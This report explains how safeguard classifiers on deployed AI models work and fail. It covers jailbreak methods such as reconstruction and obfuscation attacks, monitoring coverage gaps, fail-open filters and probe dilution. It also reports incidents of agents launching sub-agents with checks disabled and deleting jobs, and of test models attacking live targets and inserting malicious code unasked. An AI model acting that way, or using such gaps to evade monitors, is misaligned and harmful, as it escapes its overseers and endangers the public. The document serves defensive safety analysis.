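# How classifier safeguards on deployed AI models fail, and how labs detect, repair and disclose the failures

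## How a classifier guards a deployed model

A safeguard classifier is a model that judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, is dangerous, and triggers action if it is. AI companies run these classifiers beside their main models to keep people from getting help with a few severe harms, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The classifier can be a separate language model, usually a smaller one, or a lightweight component attached to the main model. Anthropic launched its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen for dangerous biology.

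Because of its training, the main model already refuses many dangerous requests. Attackers can get past that training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, such as a role-play, a cipher or a long run of faked examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's classifier design, tested thousands of jailbreaks on a Claude model whose only safeguard was refusal training. About 86% succeeded. The figure is high partly because the researchers had first discarded any attack that failed on a model with no safety training, but it still shows how little refusal training adds once an attacker has a working method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that widely known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models across the industry unless classifiers also protect them.

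Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a forbidden field. Making a biological weapon is slow and error-prone, and the company expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months and could not check whether they were right. Such a person would get little use from a jailbreak that extracts one answer, but with a universal jailbreak they could consult the model throughout the project. Anthropic admits some doubt about this reasoning, since someone might get a usable plan from a single long session and then carry it out alone.

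Developers can also repair a separate classifier quickly, without changing the main model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that producing a retrained classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it takes another one or two hours, and deploying it sometimes takes days.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical. In the design Sharma and colleagues described, the request goes first to an input classifier, which scores the whole prompt for danger. If the score is too high, the user gets no answer. The developers also trained the classifier to catch prompts that set up a code between user and model, because a coded reply would look harmless to a check that examined only the reply.

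If the prompt passes, the main model starts writing its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Users see the text as it appears, so an output classifier has to work on unfinished text. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a set limit, the system cuts the reply off, but it cannot take back the text already on the screen.

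Timing matters, and so does the software that acts on the classifier's flags. During testing of the first prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had in fact flagged the harmful text. An implementation error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

A company can respond to a flag in several ways. It can block the flagged reply as the model produces it, which can prevent the harm. It can instead just log the exchange (one user message and the model's reply to it) for later study, which can only help someone find out about the harm afterwards. It can pass the request to a fallback model, which is less capable and answers in place of the main one. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with a notice to the user each time. The company can also review the account behind the request, since its usage policy forbids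 seeking help with weapons and cyberattacks regardless of how the model replies.

### Training, thresholds and errors

A classifier needs thousands of examples of dangerous and harmless exchanges. Real examples of people building weapons with a chatbot are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues generated theirs. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Without the permitted content, the classifier learns to flag anything that mentions chemistry.

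The researchers then gave the constitution to a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and had it write requests and replies in every category. They expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added a pool of ordinary harmless text. They then fine-tuned Claude models (trained existing models further) to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. For the output classifier, they labeled each complete reply and trained the model to predict that label from every partial version of the reply. To cover a new danger, a company edits the constitution and repeats the process. For Opus 4, Anthropic used a three-part constitution, adding a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to weapons.

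The trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system responds. In an invented example, 100,000 exchanges pass through in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. With the threshold at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier flags 80 of the harmful exchanges and 50 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, is 50 divided by 99,900, or about 0.05%. With the threshold at 0.5, the same classifier flags 95 harmful exchanges and 999 harmless ones. Recall rises to 95%, but the false positive rate rises to 1%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged exchanges are harmless.

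Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of multi-turn conversations. Companies do not always balance these goals well at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable's fallback in its launch week.

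Recall is harder to measure than the false positive rate because it depends on which harmful exchanges are tested. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran its biology classifiers on several test sets. They blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, 72.3% of the items in a virology test, and 100% of the items from an internal trial in which people planned an attack. They also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. The public benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, so the low scores are less alarming than they look. Even so, a recall figure means very little without its test set. Nobody can compute recall directly on live traffic, because there is no list of the harmful exchanges that the classifier missed.

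### The first system and its successor

The main results of the January 2025 study come from classifiers for chemical weapons content, which were built on a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and guarded a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, the exact figure Anthropic published later. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

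These numbers describe a different system from the one the study is best known for. The researchers had invited 405 people to red-team an earlier prototype, meaning to attack it as a test, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, participants submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the model answering all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The study tested the later classifiers, which used less compute and had a tolerable refusal rate, only against automated attacks. The classifiers did worse in a later public challenge, again on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four went on to get answers to all eight, after about 50 hours each on average.

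*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and what the company built in response. Two kinds of attack beat the design with separate input and output classifiers, because the prompt and the reply each look harmless on their own. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as a computer program, and asks the model to assemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

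Both tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two such attacks to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy even less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that prompted it. A code word such as "food flavorings" then hides little, because the classifier also scores the prompt that set up the code. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which red teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers because a bigger model had to process every reply.

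To reduce computation, Anthropic's researchers split the work into two stages. A small first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier that uses more computation. A false alarm at the first stage adds only a little computation and the user never notices it, so that stage can flag exchanges on weak evidence. OpenAI's biology system also has two tiers, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first tier checks an exchange's topic, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

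In the version meant for real use, the first stage is an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at every token, its activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe is a simple formula that reads them. At token $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all the model's layers, $W$ and $b$ are weights that training sets, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Since the main model has done the heavy computation already, the probe is almost free. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe, against some 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

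The researchers made two changes to training to get a usable probe. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it. They also changed how training counts mistakes. A harmful exchange often opens with innocent text, and a naive method would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Their method gives those tokens almost no weight and gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful, so it also penalises confident false alarms heavily.

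When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to the second-stage classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. The combination does better than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic adds that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate internal activations than a model's output. That may well be right, but the human red teamers attacked only the combined system, so we can't tell from their results how much the probe contributed.

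Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
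| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with the computationally intensive exchange classifier. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is closer to thirtyfold. Anthropic estimates the added computation at about 1% for a model like Opus 4.

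The refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the first study's 0.38%, but the new architecture probably accounts for little of that drop, because the older design, as retuned for this comparison, already refused only 0.073%.

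The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In about 1,700 hours, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system and no universal jailbreak. By a standard statistical calculation, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the old design's rate of 0.019 per thousand. According to a footnote, red teamers in the bounty program also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without the probe, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

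### The layers around the classifier

Anthropic intended the classifier to work alongside other safeguards. One is offline monitoring, which checks stored conversations after they end. It can use larger and slower classifiers because no user is waiting, and in 2025 the company described it as an important backstop. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it after finding that the results gave staff too little to act on.

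The bug bounty, which pays outsiders to break the safeguards, has grown. It offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Contractors also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.

Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, have good reason to ask questions that a classifier would block. Anthropic can grant them exemptions, which turn a classifier off for certain users or uses, after manually reviewing their organisation. In early 2026, one life sciences company could hold up to 10,000 exemptions and a few hundred other users had them, not counting users of a version of Claude for US government staff with security clearances. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to request exemptions for individual employees; previously, one exemption covered everyone in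 the organisation. Anthropic reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

How much protection a model needs depends on what it could do without any. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. CB-1 covers help that might let an individual or small group with limited means produce a known weapon. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For CB-2, the February 2026 risk report covered moderately resourced groups, possibly with expert help. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, Anthropic later reworded the threshold in what it calls a clarification. Under the new wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

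The 2025 classifiers targeted CB-1. The February report listed no safeguard in force against novel weapons except continued monitoring of the models' capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 placed the underlying model at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

### Absent, weakened or beaten

A classifier may not run on all of the traffic. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on requests from its contractors. A classifier may also run but be weakened by a bad update, a wrongly set threshold or a fault like the one that let 128 tokens through. Even when it works as its developers built it, a clever attacker may still get past it.

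In its deployment safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic wrote that if the output classifiers went down and the model kept answering harmful questions, the company would treat the period as similar to one in which a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse". This ranking makes sense because beating a working classifier takes skill and many hours, and often leaves the attacker with a less capable model. Without the classifier, the only remaining barrier is refusal training, and old jailbreaks from the internet get past that.

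Although the bug bounty has grown, it mainly tests whether an attacker can defeat the classifier. Participants use an account and a version of the model that Anthropic sets aside for them, so they can learn a great deal about the classifier on that access route but nothing about routes that have no classifier.

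## Requests that never reach the classifier

An AI company usually offers its model through many routes. Customers use a chat website, coding tools or an API, the interface through which their own software calls the model. Employees use internal versions, outside evaluators have test accounts, and contractors rate the model's replies on separate platforms. On every route, software has to send each exchange to the classifier and act on the result. A route where this doesn't happen is called a coverage gap, and the only safeguard there is the model's own refusals.

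In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) comments on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi thinks there is a good chance that their requests never reached the classifiers and that they needed no jailbreak. This is a hunch, but Anthropic's report describes a gap that lasted eleven months and gave about 50,000 people access without a biological-weapons classifier.

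### Exemptions, settings and stolen keys

Some gaps come from exemptions that labs grant deliberately. Exemptions from the biology classifiers used to cover whole organisations, so approving a company's virologists also removed the block for its accountants and for anyone who had stolen an employee's password. The switch to individual exemptions narrows the gap, but an attacker can still avoid the block by stealing an exempt user's account.

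An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, can also be exempt. If the agent browses the internet, it may read a page in which an attacker has hidden instructions (a prompt injection) and start working for the attacker. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One reason, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents could also hijack ordinary ones to get free computing for everyday work. That would be easier and bring an immediate benefit, yet nobody is known to have done it on a significant scale.

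This is decent evidence that hijacking agents in bulk is hard. It is weaker evidence that a weapons maker would struggle, because they might need only one agent for a few weeks, although they would first have to find one with an exemption.

Companies also turn classifiers off for evaluators, who can't measure what a model can do if a classifier blocks its answers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs the model acted against real targets on the live internet, and in the most serious case it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so they were not ordinary misuse, but they happened under access that the companies had deliberately granted. In *Improving our alignment and security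 efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that, after incidents in outside testers' environments, it had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

A monitoring exemption meant for one person can extend to agents started during that person's work. In another case from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated offline monitoring. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started more agents with their permission checks off, and these also ran outside the monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has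 no monitoring record. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A new product can also go live before a safeguard works properly on it. Anthropic paraphrases some of the text that Fable 5 shows between the steps of a task, so that outsiders can't easily train their own models on it. For a few days after Fable 5's launch, a bug made this safeguard less effective on one of the routes to the model. A classifier could easily fail in the same way, because engineers also have to connect its software separately for each product.

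Leaked credentials let outsiders exploit any of these gaps. Requests made with a stolen key or password run under the owner's settings, so they skip the classifier if the owner's requests do.

### Why nobody notices

Companies judge a classifier by its recall on test sets and its false positive rate on live traffic. Neither number changes when a route goes unchecked, because both come from exchanges that the classifier did see. For safety, the important number is the share of all harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, whatever route they take. Let $h_i$ be the share of harmful exchanges that arrive by route $i$, $c_i$ the fraction of harmful exchanges on that route that the classifier checks, and $r_i$ its recall on those. The overall recall is then

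$$R = \sum_i h_i c_i r_i$$

Testing a classifier estimates its recall, $r$, but not $c$, the share of harmful exchanges that reach it. Suppose a company's classifier has a recall of 95% and checks everything except one contractor platform. If 2% of harmful exchanges pass through that platform, overall recall is only slightly lower, at 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. If users learn about the gap and half of the harmful exchanges move to the platform, overall recall drops to 47.5%, while the classifier still scores 95% on every test. The company would also see about half as many flags, and might mistake this for a drop in misuse.

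Users are unlikely to report the gap. People complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question, but hardly anyone complains about getting an answer.

A company sometimes discovers a gap in classifier coverage because of the damage that resulted. Anthropic found the unmonitored agents because one of them had deleted so many jobs. But a person who copies a laboratory procedure from a chat window causes no damage that the company could notice.

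A monitor can also read very little of a route's traffic, yet an inventory of safeguards would still list that route as monitored. Anthropic's offline monitors for its own internal traffic read every reply from the most common agent software if the model used its extended reasoning mode. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for most other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the sampling is random, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from an incident that runs to 100 exchanges.

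### Eleven months of contractor traffic

After a model's initial training, Anthropic has it write several replies to the same prompt, and human reviewers judge them on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic then uses the judgments to train the model further. Outside vendors recruit many of the reviewers, and these contractors access the model through what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms.

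Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers blocked nothing on these contractor platforms from their launch in May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, and the fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 contractors had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

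The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of the classifier's flags. If it had turned off only the blocking, staff could still have read the flagged exchanges in the logs, and the platforms would have had a form of offline monitoring. With both off, no flag reached a reviewer, and nobody had a reason to search the raw transcripts, which were the only record left.

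Anthropic's staff presumably have good reasons to use such a setting. Someone who is training or studying a model needs to see what the model itself would write, and a blocked reply doesn't show that. Most of the people typing into the human feedback platform were from outside the company, though an engineer might understandably treat the platform as internal because it exists for Anthropic's own training work.

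The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic says many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red teamer. Red teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker's would not have raised suspicion. The date suggests that Anthropic or its vendors tightened the screening in April, though The Next Web does not describe any change.

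The classifiers had never worked on this route, so the number of flags was zero from the first day, and there was no sudden drop that might have drawn attention. Anthropic's risk analysis also missed the gap, which was still open when the company published its first risk report in February 2026. Anthropic now admits that it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after the February report, and the unprotected period ended in April. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web explains who noticed the setting or whether Anthropic closed the gap by removing the setting from the platforms. Also in April, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained a key through one of these platforms. Investigating that incident may well have led staff to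 the setting, but this is a guess based on the dates.

Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also believes there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This seems right, because the people who looked for risks in February did not think of a route used by 50,000 people and may well have missed smaller ones. thezvi shares this concern and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and reach an enormous scale.

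### What the transcript search can rule out

Anthropic could not look up old flags, so it had Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, check every message that people had sent on the platforms during the eleven months for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises.

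| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All other traffic | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read. Anthropic says they did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning the information could be used for legitimate research or for a weapon. Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk.

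According to The Next Web, staff drew the sample of 30 at random from the flagged red-teaming transcripts. It therefore supports an estimate only for those 378 transcripts, not for the 133 million exchanges. If a fraction $p$ of the transcripts showed misuse, the chance of seeing none in 30 random draws would be about $(1-p)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%, so a sample with no misuse is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to nearly 10%. Because the 30 came from only 378 transcripts, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 34 transcripts, or 9%.

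If the red-teaming transcripts included 34 cases of misuse, a sample like this would have about a one in twenty chance of missing all of them. Staff could have removed the doubt by reading the other 348 transcripts, which is little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic reports that they did.

Even a full reading of the transcripts might not have settled the matter, because malicious and honest red teamers ask the same questions, such as how to grow a pathogen. Anthropic's footnote describes red teaming as a job open to a threat actor. Setting these transcripts aside as deliberate exercises makes sense for finding ordinary contractors who strayed into dangerous subjects, but much less sense for finding such a threat actor. At least some of the 378 transcripts probably came from contractors. Clubic describes the red teamers as internal teams, which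 would be less worrying, but Anthropic counted its own teams separately, and the footnote is about jobs at vendors.

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, so the result here depends on what Sonnet 5 failed to flag, not on sampling. If the ordinary contractor traffic contained $N$ transcripts of real misuse, and Sonnet 5 had a recall of $r$ with independent misses, the chance that it flagged none of them would be $(1-r)^N$. With a recall of 90%, the search would rule out two or more cases at 95% confidence. With a recall of 50% it would rule out five or more, and with 20%, fourteen or more.

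These numbers are small for 50,000 people, which makes the search quite informative about careless or widespread misuse. If hundreds of contractors had been asking openly about weapons, even a mediocre classifier would almost certainly have caught some of those requests.

But the independence assumption fails for a careful person, because someone who disguises one question will probably disguise them all, and a trick that gets past Sonnet 5 once may get past it every time. Neither press account gives a recall figure for the search, and a single figure would be of limited use because recall depends heavily on the test set.

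The method may have made disguised requests harder to spot. According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 read the messages people typed. If it did not also see the model's replies, it had less information than Anthropic's exchange classifiers do.

Anthropic could have used the red teamers to measure recall. Some of them had presumably been assigned to ask about biological weapons, and the company should know which exercises those were. The share of the transcripts from those exercises that Sonnet 5 flagged would be a direct estimate of its recall on the same platforms and in the same period. That estimate would be far better than none, though it would be of little use for judging recall on people who were hiding what they wanted.

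Anthropic also notes that most conversations on the platforms were short, while it estimates that a weapons project needs help over weeks. This is somewhat reassuring, since a long project would be awkward to carry out in short conversations. But a contractor who averaged eight exchanges a day could have asked one question in each of many conversations, and someone would have to group the transcripts by person to detect this.

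Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in the August report, where it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one reason it gives is that the individual requests in a weapons project can look harmless and become suspicious only when read together. If so, a search that scores each transcript separately will tend to miss users who spread their requests across many transcripts. The press accounts do not mention any search by contractor.

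No outsider appears to have checked this part of the report. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review covered a different section and was based only on the text of the internal report.

The search is good evidence that contractors did not misuse the model openly and in large numbers, but it is poor evidence about whether one determined person did, especially one with a red-teaming job. Anthropic's conclusion may still be correct, but the search is only a small part of the reason to think so. The main reason is that very few people want to build such weapons, and fewer still would think of joining a data-labelling firm to do it.

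Anthropic could run the search only because it had kept the transcripts. It could not do the same for customers whose data it does not store, and with the 30-day retention it now favours, it could search only the last month of an eleven-month gap. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, for business customers who want no retention, Anthropic has introduced a system that monitors for misuse automatically without keeping the data. If a setting also turned off that monitoring, the company would have no transcripts to search afterwards.

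### The key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that identifies the caller to Anthropic's servers. They used the key to access models unrelated to their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. No biological-weapons classifier blocked any requests on this route either.

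Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to a limited number of partners because it worried about misuse, mainly hacking. The model was also strong in biology. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third party's summary of the company's assessment, Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold and could give specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. The same summary lists real-time classifiers and controls on exemptions among the protections Anthropic relied on for this model, but the contractors with the key had access to the model without the classifiers.

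Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of receiving a tip about it and closed the access path the same day, but the path had already been open for weeks. Nobody took the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low, and agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the key for biological weapons. The blogger worries more that someone used it for distillation, which means collecting a model's replies in order to train another model on them. This is a plausible worry, because distillation has an obvious commercial payoff and a copied model might have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

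The incident may be one the press covered in April, when Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos with the help of a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. They had learned the naming pattern from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. They reportedly asked for simple things such as websites and avoided anything related to hacking, so that Anthropic would not notice them.

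*Anthropic*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, adds that the group met in a private Discord channel and had used the model since the day it was announced, about two weeks earlier. An Anthropic spokesperson said at the time that the company was investigating a report of possible access through a third party's environment.

The month, the model, the contractor and the two weeks all match the August report, but the method doesn't quite match. The group Bloomberg described guessed an address and used a contractor's access, while the contractors in the August report exploited a flaw to get a key. The two reports could describe one incident or two. In either case, the intruders got in through a contractor and did not attack the classifier.

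Other developers could have similar gaps, since they also buy human feedback from outside firms. Mercor handled data for several model developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the firm after the breach. Anthropic states that it publishes such failures partly so that other companies will check for the same ones, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports does not show that rivals have no gaps, because Anthropic could have truthfully reported none in February.

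## Classifiers that run but stop catching harmful requests

A classifier can run on every route and still miss more harmful exchanges than it did at launch. The cause may be an overloaded server, a new kind of request, an updated model or a well-meant adjustment. Checking only whether the classifier is switched on will not reveal the problem.

### Timeouts, outages and bugs

The system calls the classifier for each request, and sometimes the classifier crashes or takes too long. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the system then refuses the request (failing closed) or lets it through unchecked (failing open).

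Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service with a content filter that fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The customer's program receives the model's full reply with code 200, the standard web code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error entry in the response's `content_filter_results` field.

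Developers can easily overlook this entry. When a reply passes the filter, the response carries no moderation details, and the field that records why the model stopped writing contains "stop" or "length". An unfiltered reply arrives with the same code and the same values in that field, so a program that checks only whether the filter blocked anything will treat it as safe. Microsoft advises customers to look for the error entry as well, but its documentation has used two names for the field that contains it, `content_filter_results` and, in November 2025, `content_filter_result`. A program that looks under the wrong name will miss the error.

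The error entry goes to whoever sent the request. On Azure this is usually a business that wants to keep hateful, sexual or violent text away from its users, so it has a reason to act on the warning. With a biological-weapons classifier, the sender could be the person the company wants to stop. We also can't infer from Microsoft's choice what AI labs do when a weapons classifier times out. Anthropic has at least considered this case, since in 2025 it ranked an outage as worse than a universal jailbreak.

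A developer described making the opposite choice in *Content filter down?*, an old thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer's app sent each reply from text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, to a separate filter. Because the filter was returning an error, the developer held back the replies, even though they still counted against the app's quota. Another user recommended retrying after one second and giving up after five attempts.

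Failing closed is disruptive, but people notice it. Suppose a classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If the system fails closed, users lose the service for those 43 minutes and complain, whereas if it fails open, they notice nothing. If harmful requests are no more likely than others to go unchecked, average recall hardly changes either, falling from 95% to about 94.9%. But timeouts are more common on requests that take a long time to check, and those may well be riskier than average.

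A two-stage system allows a compromise if its second stage goes down. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, Anthropic could refuse everything the first-stage probe flagged. Refusals would rise from 0.05% to 5.5% of exchanges, but the rest would go through as usual.

A bug can also weaken a filter unnoticed while every service is running, as when Anthropic's prototype let through up to 128 extra tokens. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a bug had let ChatGPT produce sexual content for users registered as minors, and said it was deploying a fix. OpenAI did not say whether the fault was in a classifier or in the model's own behaviour, so the case is only loosely comparable to a failed weapons classifier.

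### Text the classifier misses

A classifier may respond on time but receive only part of the conversation. If it accepts less text than the main model, the software has to cut long conversations to fit. The classifier then scores the rest as usual, and the score doesn't indicate that text is missing. For example, if the software keeps only the latest messages, the classifier doesn't receive an early message that would have revealed what the user wanted.

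A classifier can also miss harmful text that it receives in full. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by huge amounts of ordinary computer code. They also made harmless prompts in much the same way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

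| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
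| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose each token in a 300-token harmful request scores +10, and each harmless token scores −1. The request averages +10 on its own, but inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for harmless code. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that matter most, but the combined weight of so many harmless tokens can still outweigh the request.

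Google's selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps only the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. Training on long prompts also solved the dilution problem, but raised the training cost 22-fold. Keeping only the highest score risks false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain something that looks dangerous by accident. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

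The attention probe looked best on false positives alone, since it flagged none of the long harmless prompts, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the long attacks. Researchers found this weakness in testing, and Google used the findings when it put probes on Gemini, so this isn't a known failure in a live product. The tests covered only cyberattacks in user input. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared Anthropic's probe with other classifiers on stored jailbreaks, so that comparison can't show how well the probe works on longer exchanges.

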